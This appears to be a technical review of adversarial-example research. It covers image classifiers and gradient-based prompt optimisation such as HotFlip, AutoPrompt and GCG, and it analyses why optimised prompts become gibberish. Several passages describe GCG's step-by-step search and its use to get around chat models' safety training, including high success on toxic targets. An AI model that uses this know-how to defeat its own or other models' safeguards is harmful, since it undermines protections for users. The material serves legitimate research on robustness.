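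Generalisation errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every data point. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, showed this with data whose manifold is known exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in a 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on.

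"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, and found no errors on 20 million new points. It then attacked the network, rescaling the point after each step so that it stayed on its sphere. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

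This is possible because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies very close to any equator we choose. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. Suppose a network is wrong everywhere in a cap around one pole that covers 1% of the sphere. On an ordinary globe, the cap starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator, far from most points. In 500 dimensions, it starts at about 0.10, close to the equator and therefore to most points.

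A cap is the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from the average point. For any network with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top share μ of a normal distribution begins. In 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. In this task, the only way to move errors far from the data is to make them almost impossibly rare. The problem is also specific to high dimensions, and the attack found no errors when the space had fewer than 100.

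The spheres are a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, but they are a poor model of most images. Each point on a sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 tangent directions and one normal direction. Estimates for photographs mostly suggest more normal directions than tangent ones, except when the photographs are densely textured.

Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether their theorem about spheres applied to MNIST. They built an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and is, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so the geometry of the digits doesn't force errors to be that close. Stutz and colleagues' results also fit the sphere theorem poorly, since ordinary attacks succeeded about as often when the test error fell.

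### On-manifold attacks on photographs

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that on-manifold attacks can be more successful than off-manifold ones. The first test compared an ordinary pixel attack with one that changes the inputs of an image generator. The table gives the accuracy of normally trained networks, so lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

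| Images | No attack | Pixel attack | Attack through a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| ImageNet | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |

The generator attack was more successful than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, and the comparison favours it because it has no limit on how much it can change the pixels. The two attacks still exploit partly different weaknesses. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist the pixel attack classified 50.18% of images correctly under that attack but only 8.51% under the generator attack.

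In their second test, Xiao and colleagues confined changes to CIFAR-10 photographs either to the 500 principal components along which the class varies most or to the 500 along which it varies least, with the same size limit for both. Accuracy fell to 12% in the first case and 22% in the second, so changes along the high-variance directions did more damage. Shamir and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks on the same photographs needed changes about six times as long as unrestricted ones. The two results seem to conflict, but the tests compared different sets of directions. Xiao and colleagues compared equal numbers and left out the 2,072 in between, whereas Shamir and colleagues compared 128 on-manifold directions with all the rest. The network may be less sensitive to the lowest-variance directions than to others off the manifold, and an attacker can use all the off-manifold directions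 at once.

It is also doubtful that a step within the top 500 components stays on the manifold. Those components span a flat space, while the photographs probably lie on a curved surface of far lower dimension, so most points in that space are not photographs. A generator can model a curved surface, but it makes errors too. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, Stutz and colleagues found that most of their "on-manifold" adversarial images were not very realistic. When a classifier mislabels such an image, we can't tell whether the classifier failed on the manifold or the generator produced an image off it.

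Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, estimated the manifold from the distances between images instead of using a generator. They also found misclassified images on their estimated manifold, but a finite sample of images limits this estimate too.

Even with better estimates, the boundary of the set of photographs would be unclear. Kindermans and Staats point out that lenses and image compression leave faint distortions in real photographs. An image with a little noise might therefore be off the manifold of perfect photographs but on the manifold of those that cameras actually produce. There is good evidence that ordinary attacks on natural images mostly move in directions in which photographs vary little, but nobody has shown what share of adversarial images lies strictly off the manifold.

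### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation of adversarial images that does not depend on the manifold. It argues that images contain faint patterns that predict the label, that networks learn them because they improve accuracy, and that attacks reverse these patterns.

They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. If the labels y are 1 and −1, a feature is useful when it is correlated with the label:

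E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but adversarial perturbations can make it unreliable. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it does not penalise a network for using such features.

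A small example shows how this can happen without any unused directions. Suppose every image has two coordinates, each normally distributed within a class. The first is visible to people and averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is too faint to see and averages 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Used alone, the first coordinate gives the right answer 84% of the time and the second 98%. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives

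score = 1 × (first coordinate) + 200 × (second coordinate).

An average cat scores 5. Lowering its second coordinate by 0.025 brings the score to zero, and any further reduction changes the classifier's answer. The altered cat is 2.5 standard deviations from the average cat in that coordinate, which is unusual but well within the range of the data. No other classifier would be more accurate on ordinary images, so the attack does not exploit a lack of training.

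To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then gave it the new label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of frogs labelled as ships. The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

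When the new classes were chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a second version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that learned only the visible content would get every test photograph wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The faint changes must therefore contain information that also helps to classify unaltered photographs.

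Ilyas and colleagues also removed non-robust features from the training data. They started with a network trained to resist attacks and made new images that preserved only the features this network used. Ordinary training on the new images produced a network that classified 21.85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. Ordinary training on the original images gave 0%, and training on adversarial examples gave 70.9%. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not just on the training method.

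Non-robust features could also explain transfer, where an adversarial input made for one network also fools another. Networks trained separately on similar data can learn the same faint patterns. In a comparison of five network designs, those that learned more from the mislabelled images were also easier to fool with adversarial images made for another network.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images that are useless for training a new network to classify ordinary ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether non-robust features are really useful.

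### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. Interpretability researchers often treat each feature as a direction in activation space. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

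Suppose the activation vector h is a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each of length 1 and multiplied by its strength aᵢ. Reading off the strength of feature j gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference. It is usually small, because few features are active in any one image.

For example, suppose the direction for "dog" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features. An ordinary photograph might activate three of them at full strength, which adds 0.3 to the reading for "dog". The network can learn to ignore readings this low. But an attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as a real dog would, without adding any evidence of a dog to the image.

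This explanation makes it likely that the image is off the manifold, but does not assume it. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) expect such changes to be off-manifold in general, because natural images do not activate features in these combinations.

The evidence that superposition causes vulnerability is strongest in small artificial networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature appears rarely in the data. Networks that stored more features were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced the number they stored.

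Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition from a network trained on an artificial classification task by giving it as many inner dimensions as classes, so that no directions had to overlap. In 1,000 attempts, they found no change to an input that altered the network's answer without also altering the correct one. They also found that attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data had led the networks to arrange their features in the same way. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred.

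For real image classifiers, the evidence is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of attack-resistant networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But activations could also become easier to rebuild for other reasons, such as varying in fewer directions.

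Stevinson and colleagues narrowed a late layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested whether overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that makes the classifier label a truck as a car might also make the picture look less like a horse to the classifier. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions, so these overlaps explain little about attacks on a less compressed network.

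Strong weight decay raised this correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 even without a narrow layer, because it led the network to use fewer dimensions. Weight decay also shrinks the leftover weights in untrained directions, so it could reduce one cause of vulnerability while adding to another.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi gave Gorton and Lewis's small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. Training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of rarity tested. The network then had fewer features to store, so superposition decreased.

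The design makes this result likely. The weak features never exceed 0.2, while the attack can change the input by a total length of about 1, enough to overwhelm any of them. Also, the task is to reconstruct the input, so there are no labels for the weak features to predict. The experiment shows how the two explanations could fit together, but not that they do in an image classifier.

### Which explanations are compatible?

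The relabelling experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that leftover random weights are the main cause of adversarial examples in ordinary image classifiers. Leftover weights come from one network's random start and contain no information about the classes, so a new network should learn nothing useful from changes that exploit them. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar objection to Tanay and Griffin's view that adversarial examples result from overfitting. Leftover weights and overfitting could still contribute. The dimpled manifold model is harder to test this way, because training shapes the dimples, and networks trained on the same photographs could develop similar ones.

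The finding that attacks leave the manifold is consistent with attacks using non-robust features, which are real features of the data. For example, a faint pattern may be common in photographs of dogs but never occur together with the visible shape of a cat. An attack that adds this pattern to a photograph of a cat produces an image unlike any real photograph.

In some cases, the disagreement is only about words. In Haldar and colleagues' example of birds and insects, the presence of a beak counts as off-manifold because it varies little. The same feature is also non-robust if a small change can reverse it.

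Superposition can't be the only cause of vulnerability, because the two-coordinate classifier of cats and dogs is vulnerable even though it has a separate dimension for each feature. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause in practice. They suggest that it also explains the relabelling experiment, because the adversarial changes would contain overlapping combinations of useful features that a new network can learn from.

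If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, an image classifier with enough dimensions to keep all its features separate should be much harder to attack, whereas if non-robust features are the main cause, it should remain vulnerable as long as it uses them. Gorton and Lewis could not test this because they had no way to control superposition in a real network.

### Projecting images back onto the manifold

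If attacks work by leaving the manifold, moving an image back onto it should undo them. Several early defences tried this with a generator trained on clean images. They searched the generator's possible outputs for the image closest to the input, then passed that image to the classifier.

Stutz and colleagues' results on artificial letters suggest that this could work if the manifold were known perfectly, since the closest letter was almost always the original. But their search was given the correct letter and font, which a defence would have to work out. They also used the original image to measure distances on EMNIST, and they note that these measurements therefore can't be used to detect attacks.

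Defences of this kind did badly in practice. Stutz and colleagues report that a 2018 evaluation by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that only adversarial training was effective. Kindermans and Staats cite the same evaluation to show that defences based on the off-manifold hypothesis have performed poorly.

Their failure does not show that attacks stay on the manifold, because a learned generator can fail to reproduce real photographs and can produce unrealistic ones. Projection also can't correct errors on images that the generator can produce. Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled only 0.26% of their generator's adversarial images correctly, and projecting those images onto the same generator's output would leave them unchanged.

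## How does gradient search find prompts, and why do they stop looking like text?

An attack on an image can follow the gradient in small steps, but tokens are discrete and can't be changed gradually. Gradient search for prompts therefore uses the gradient only to guess which token swaps are worth trying, then runs the model to see which work. The resulting prompts are often gibberish, even when the target output is an ordinary sentence.

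### Gradients for whole tokens

Suppose we want a prompt that makes a language model continue with "The museum opens at nine." The loss is the negative log-probability of that sentence given the prompt p:

L(p) = −log P(target | p).

To differentiate the loss, we write each token of the prompt as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the prompt's token is 1 and the others are 0. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. The multiplication also works for values between 0 and 1, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry, even though real prompts only use 0 and 1.

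Let g(i, b) be the gradient for token b at position i. Replacing token a with token b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so

change in loss ≈ g(i, b) − g(i, a).

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible swap. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, that is about 640,000 swaps, each of which would otherwise need its own forward pass.

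Here is an example with invented numbers. The current prompt has a loss of 9.0, and one of its tokens is "table", with a gradient of 0.4. The gradient favours three replacements:

| Replacement for "table" | Gradient | Estimated loss | Loss when we run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gallery" | −2.1 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| "clock" | −1.6 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| "visitor" | −0.9 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The swap with the best estimate raises the loss, and the one ranked third lowers it most, making the target sentence about three times as probable. The estimates can be this wrong because the gradient describes only how the loss changes near the starting embedding. Moving 1% of the way from "table" to "gallery" might well lower the loss by 0.025, as the gradient predicts, but the full swap is a hundred times as long, and the loss can start rising along the way.

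Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how unreliable the gradient's estimate is when searching for prompts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Among swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients, those ranked near the top were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, although most of the largest improvements were near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens helped more often. The gradient is therefore useful for making a shortlist of tokens but a poor way to choose among them.

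### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to fool a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. The method changed single characters, ranking the possible changes only by how much they were estimated to increase the classifier's error. It used a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step rather than only the best. By changing at most 10% of the characters, it made the classifier give a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. People could still read the altered stories, and their median accuracy at naming the topic fell by less than two percentage points.

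HotFlip's output stayed close to ordinary text because it made a few changes to a real story. Later methods wrote new tokens from scratch.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short sequence that would change a model's answer when added to any input. Their search starts from a repeated word such as "the" and uses the gradient, averaged over a batch of inputs, to shortlist replacements for each position. A beam search then compares the replacements by their actual loss on the batch. Adding one word reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 46%. Three words reduced it to 29.1%, and ten to 13%.

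*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same search to help a model rather than fool it. It added a few tokens and a blank to each film review, and treated the word the model filled in as its verdict. At each step, the search shortlisted the k most promising tokens for one position, ran the model on each and kept the best. With the resulting prompt, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. The search also chose which words counted as a positive or negative verdict, so the added tokens may not account for the whole gain. The tokens looked like nonsense, which shows that this kind of search can produce unreadable prompts even when it isn't used for an attack.

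Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) extends the shortlist to every position. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and used it to find prompts that got around the safety training of chat models. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient for every token at every position.
2. Shortlist the k tokens with the best gradients at each position.
3. Make a batch of candidate prompts, each of which replaces one randomly chosen token with one from the shortlist for its position.
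4. Run the model on all the candidates and keep the one with the lowest loss.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made a model produce a chosen harmless continuation. They shortlisted 256 tokens per position and tested 256 candidates per step for up to 50 steps, so the search tested at most 12,800 of about 10^47 possible prompts.

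GCG has many uses besides attacks. For example, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) uses it to find a prompt that matches a given picture. It is still a common baseline for newer methods, as in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which tests 512 candidates at each step.

### What the loss leaves out

The loss for the museum sentence depends only on how probable the sentence is after the prompt, not on how probable the prompt itself is. A readable prompt therefore has no advantage over an unreadable one that works equally well.

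Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain the omission with Bayes' rule. If we see an answer a and want to know which question q led to it, the rule gives

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) · P(q).

GCG maximises only P(a | q). Leaving out P(q) amounts to assuming that every string of tokens is equally likely to be the question.

Suppose a normal question has a probability of 10^−15 and gives the desired answer half the time, while a string of gibberish has a probability of 10^−45 and gives it 90% of the time. GCG ranks the gibberish higher. If the score were multiplied by P(q), the normal question would score more than 10^29 times higher than the gibberish.

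Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this on 371 pairs of trivia questions and answers, using a small model they had trained on such pairs. The prompts GCG found tended to make the answer more probable than the original questions did, but were far less probable as text.

Using the gradient isn't what makes prompts stop looking like text. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for such searches, includes methods that measure only the loss and propose changes by random or genetic search. With the same loss, these methods should favour readable prompts no more than GCG does, unless the changes they propose tend towards ordinary text.

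### How rare is ordinary text?

A search that isn't constrained to readable text is unlikely to produce it by chance. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^20, or about 10^90, different 20-token prompts, and only a tiny fraction of them are readable.

We can use perplexity to put an upper limit on the number of ordinary strings. A string with a perplexity of 20 has an average probability of 1/20 per token (the geometric mean), so a 20-token string has a total probability of 1/20^20. At most 20^20 strings, or about 10^26, can be at least this probable, because otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than one. That is at most about one in 10^64 of all possible 20-token strings.

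A perplexity limit of 20 is strict for such short texts, because they give a model little context. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, measured the perplexity of 12-token extracts from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They concluded that a prompt of that length with a perplexity of up to about 400 could reasonably count as ordinary. Even with this higher limit, at most 10^52 of the 20-token strings qualify, or one in 10^38.

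These figures alone don't show that most working prompts are gibberish, because readable strings might be much more likely to work. But even if readable strings were 10^18 times as likely to work as unreadable ones, working unreadable prompts would outnumber working readable ones by about 10^46 to one under the stricter limit.

A language model also responds to unreadable prompts, because it calculates a probability for every possible next token after any string and has no separate output for "this is not text". Its training data contain almost none of the 10^90 strings, so its response to most of them depends on how it generalises from the few that it was trained on. The loss is defined for every string, so a search can reduce it even among unreadable ones.

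GCG doesn't draw strings at random, so the counting argument shows only that there are probably many unreadable solutions. The solution GCG reaches depends on where the search starts and how it moves.

### How the search procedure adds to the effect

GCG often starts from random tokens. To turn 20 random tokens into a sentence, it would have to replace nearly all of them. But it can stop as soon as the target is probable enough, so tokens that don't make the target less probable can stay.

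The starting point also affects how readable the prompts are, even when the loss includes the probability of the prompt. Nando Tezoh and colleagues added this term to GCG's loss, and its prompts were still mostly gibberish when the search started from random tokens. They became much more fluent when it started from questions written by a second model, which had learned to work backwards from answers.

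Part of the problem is that the search swaps one token at a time. To change "New York" to "Los Angeles" one word at a time, it has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles". If neither is an improvement, a search that keeps only the best candidate is unlikely to reach "Los Angeles". Thompson and colleagues found that GCG frequently gets stuck at prompts that no available swap improves. In Cardoso and colleagues' experiments, separate runs from the same starting prompt often ended with quite different results. A fluent start led to a better result than a random one in 62% of comparisons, so starting from gibberish can also make the search less effective.

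A fixed prompt length adds tokens that serve no purpose. If eight tokens are enough to produce the continuation and the prompt has ten positions, the search still has to fill the other two. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73% of their ten-token prompts without changing the continuation. They also found that allowing more than ten tokens only added useless ones, while allowing fewer was usually not enough.

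Starting from real text and restricting the swaps avoids these problems, but it leaves far fewer inputs that work. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words, they allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. They then fooled a sentiment classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

### Evil twins

A prompt that produces one chosen sentence may have little else in common with a natural prompt for it. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) set the harder task of finding a prompt that reproduces the whole range of responses to a natural one.

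They measure the difference between a natural prompt p* and a candidate p with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

d(p* ‖ p) = E[log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)],

where the average E is over responses d that the model generates from p*. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give every response the same probability.

In practice, they sample 100 responses to the natural prompt. The first term in the formula doesn't depend on p, so minimising the divergence on these samples means finding the prompt that makes them most probable:

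maximise log P(d₁ | p) + … + log P(d₁₀₀ | p).

This is the same kind of loss as for the museum sentence, with 100 targets instead of one, so GCG can minimise it. Like that loss, it doesn't include the probability of p.

They ran the search for 100 instructions on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the responses and asked it to guess each instruction. When GCG started from arbitrary tokens, it did about as well as GPT-4, with a lower divergence in 54% of cases. When it started from GPT-4's guess, it improved on that guess in about nine cases out of ten, but the improved prompt was usually unreadable. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the words "aerate soil" remained, surrounded by fragments that included the Hungarian word for "two".

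For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a divergence of 16.3. The optimised prompt is garbled but is a closer match, with a divergence of 4.4. For a 100-token response, this means that each token is on average about 4% less probable after the garbled prompt than after the original instruction, compared with 15% less after GPT-4's guess.

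The effect has exceptions. In one case, the search left GPT-4's guess unchanged. The guess was a fluent question about the meaning of a quotation, and its divergence was already only 1.2.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues also removed about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens, keeping only those found in a sample of English text. The prompts had fewer odd characters but were still garbled, and they matched the original instructions about as well as before. This fits the counting argument, because 17,000 tokens still allow about 10^85 strings of length 20. Penalising improbable prompts made them more fluent, but in most cases they matched the original instructions less well.

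Many of the prompts also worked on models other than Vicuna. GPT-4 judged whether each response faithfully answered the original instruction, and gave the top mark to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro and 36 of 100 from Claude 3 Haiku. This test is much looser than the KL divergence, because a model that recognises "aerate soil" among the fragments could give a suitable answer without treating the rest of the prompt as Vicuna does.

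### Soft prompts

A soft prompt avoids the difficulty of discrete tokens, because its vectors can take any value. The loss is then a smooth function of the prompt, so ordinary gradient descent works:

Z ← Z − η ∇L(Z),

where Z is the list of vectors and η is the step size. The search needs no shortlist and no trial swaps.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) used soft prompts to adapt a model to a task, keeping the model's weights fixed and training only the prompt's vectors. For T5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 numbers. On the same model, soft prompts of 100 vectors matched the results of retraining all the weights on a set of language tasks.

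These vectors usually don't correspond to readable text. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, point out that token embeddings are sparsely scattered in a high-dimensional space, so a freely chosen vector is probably far from all of them. Replacing each vector with its nearest token generally produces gibberish, and the performance gain disappears. The model also never received vectors from between the token embeddings during training.

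Some methods try to keep the vectors close to real tokens. One, PEZ, computes the gradient at the nearest tokens but applies it to the free vectors, so that the final prompt can consist of tokens. When Patel and colleagues tested a small model on yes-or-no questions, it scored 62% with a soft prompt and 38% with either a PEZ prompt or no prompt. But always answering "yes" also scores about 62% on this dataset, so the test is weak evidence that the soft prompt taught the model the task.

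A less strict method, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* uses for comparison, allows each vector to be a weighted average of token embeddings. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so each vector stays within the region the embeddings enclose. Another constraint pushes each average towards a single token.

Even when a vector stays close to a token, the token may reveal little about what the vector does. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) cites work by Khashabi and colleagues in which the nearest tokens sometimes misrepresented the task or even contradicted it. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), soft prompts for finding objects in pictures started from the embedding of a space character. When the researchers asked the model to describe the trained vectors, it usually identified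 them as a space, although they steered it towards detecting objects.

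## What do optimised prompts contain, and how does a language model process them?

Optimised prompts look like gibberish, but some of their tokens affect the model's output far more than others. Researchers identify these by deleting, replacing or reordering tokens in a working prompt and checking whether the model still produces the same continuation.

### Deleting tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues did this with six open models. They had each model continue Wikipedia passages by a few words, then searched for a ten-token prompt that produced exactly the same continuation. Their main results cover 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on a public dataset, the Pile.

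One of the continuations was "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The original passage introduced it with the names of a critic and a magazine, the word "wrote" and an opening quotation mark. The optimised prompt contains "critics", the name "Ryan", a number and some fragments of words. These don't form a sentence, but the prompt also ends with an opening quotation mark.

The researchers then deleted tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed the same. The film prompt lost its number and several fragments but kept "critics" and the quotation mark. They could shorten 73% of the prompts, which lost an average of 2.6 tokens. For the other five models, the share ranged from 27% to 86%.

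Digits, punctuation, bits of code and other non-words made up 47% of the deleted, or prunable, tokens but 24% of those that remained. This fits the idea that prunable tokens just fill the prompt's fixed length.

### Fillers, keywords and the last token

Rakotonirina and colleagues next replaced each token in the shortened prompts, one at a time, with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Half had 15 substitutes or fewer, but some had so many that the average was 303.

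A token with many unrelated substitutes is a filler. There has to be a token in that position, but it hardly matters which. A token with few substitutes is a keyword, and its substitutes usually have a related meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

Changing a keyword sometimes changes the continuation in a way that makes sense. One prompt contained "feather", ended with "collectively" and produced "as if they were a single bird". Replacing "feather" with "bands" changed "bird" to "band". The tendency is weak, though. Among replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word in 59% of cases, while the token it replaced was closer to the new word in 48%.

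The prompts are also easier to understand than they look. The four researchers read each prompt alongside its continuation and marked the tokens that seemed important to them. The marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, and the rest had a median of 15.

The last token of an optimised prompt is the hardest to change. The researchers could almost never delete or replace it without ruining the continuation. To see why, they counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in the Pile. Most pairs inside the optimised prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as pairs in natural text.

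An optimised prompt can therefore be off-distribution as a whole and still make a continuation probable, because parts of it match patterns the model learned from ordinary text. In the film example, a mention of critics followed by an opening quotation mark commonly introduces a verdict on a film, and the model can presumably use this pattern despite the noise between the two.

However, the order of the tokens also matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens except the last, almost nothing of the original continuation remained. This may be partly because some neighbouring tokens belong together. When a pair of neighbouring tokens occurred in the Pile in either order, the prompt had them in the more common order 60.5% of the time.

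The model also relies on a few keywords and the final token when it processes natural text. The researchers could delete tokens from more than 99% of the original Wikipedia passages, which lost 61% of their length on average and often ended up as telegraphic fragments. These passages were about four times as long as the optimised prompts, so they had more tokens to spare, but 95% lost at least one of their last ten tokens. The last token was again by far the most important, and shuffling was just as destructive.

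### Cues about the source

The keywords in an optimised prompt don't have to come from the target text. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) used GCG to find 20-token prompts for 800 target sentences on four chat models, two sizes each of LLaMA 2 and Vicuna. On average, a prompt shared only about two tokens with its target, and prompts that shared more were not significantly more successful.

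Many prompts instead contained a cue about where the target came from. Prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although these words never appeared in the targets. Prompts for news headlines sometimes included "news" or "title". The models' training data probably included both kinds of text, so such a cue could make an encyclopaedic sentence or a headline more likely.

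The search also succeeds more often when the target is ordinary text. On the smaller LLaMA 2 model, it succeeded for 40% of the Wikipedia sentences but less than 3% of the random token strings that Cherepanova and Zou used as targets. Developers had fine-tuned a version of the same model to forget the Harry Potter books, which made facts from the books less probable. The success rate for those facts was 66% on the original model and 36% on the fine-tuned version.

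The success rate was 55% for toxic sentences, higher than for Wikipedia sentences. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety training doesn't carry over to off-distribution prompts. The toxic sentences may also have been easier targets because, like the Wikipedia ones, they had low perplexity.

As text, the prompts were about as improbable as random tokens, but they were slightly more ordered. On a measure of how unpredictable a token is given the previous one, they were about a fifth of the way from random strings to natural prompts.

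Cherepanova and Zou's optimised prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one random token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, and removing all the punctuation broke 97% of those for LLaMA 2. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten 73% of their prompts by looking for a token they could remove without breaking the prompt. Only about two tokens in ten were expendable, though, so removing one at random would have broken roughly 80% of their prompts, which agrees fairly well with Cherepanova and Zou's result.

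### Rare words in unusual proportions

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied a wider range of models: 17 open ones with up to 3 billion weights, and a small one that they trained on simple children's stories. The small model's vocabulary contained only whole words, so its optimised prompts could not include word fragments. As in the earlier work on evil twins, each optimised prompt had to reproduce the whole range of responses to a natural prompt.

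They measured a token's influence by deleting it and calculating how much the model's responses changed:

influence of token i = d(p ‖ p without token i),

where d is the KL divergence. For the natural prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the full stop had an influence of 14.8 and "Tom" 7.7. The optimised prompt for the same responses is a list of unrelated words, also with a full stop at the end. The full stop had an influence of 16.2, and the next most influential word, "Bee", had 2.8. Across the models, both kinds of prompt depended heavily on one token, which was often punctuation, and nouns were the most common type of token overall.

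For the two models whose training data they could examine, Melamed, McCabe and Huang found that optimised prompts contained rarer tokens than natural prompts did, and that their tokens were more evenly distributed. Ordinary language repeats a few words, such as "the", very often and uses most others rarely. Normalised entropy measures this evenness, and is 1 if every token that appears is equally common. In the story model it was 0.71 for natural prompts and 0.90 for optimised ones, and in Pythia-1.4B it was 0.80 and 0.93. One would expect this from a search that draws on the whole vocabulary and doesn't favour common words.

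### Is there a separate pathway for gibberish?

The dissections suggest that a model handles optimised prompts much like other text. But in an earlier study, *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) concluded that language models have accidentally developed a distinct pathway for unnatural input.

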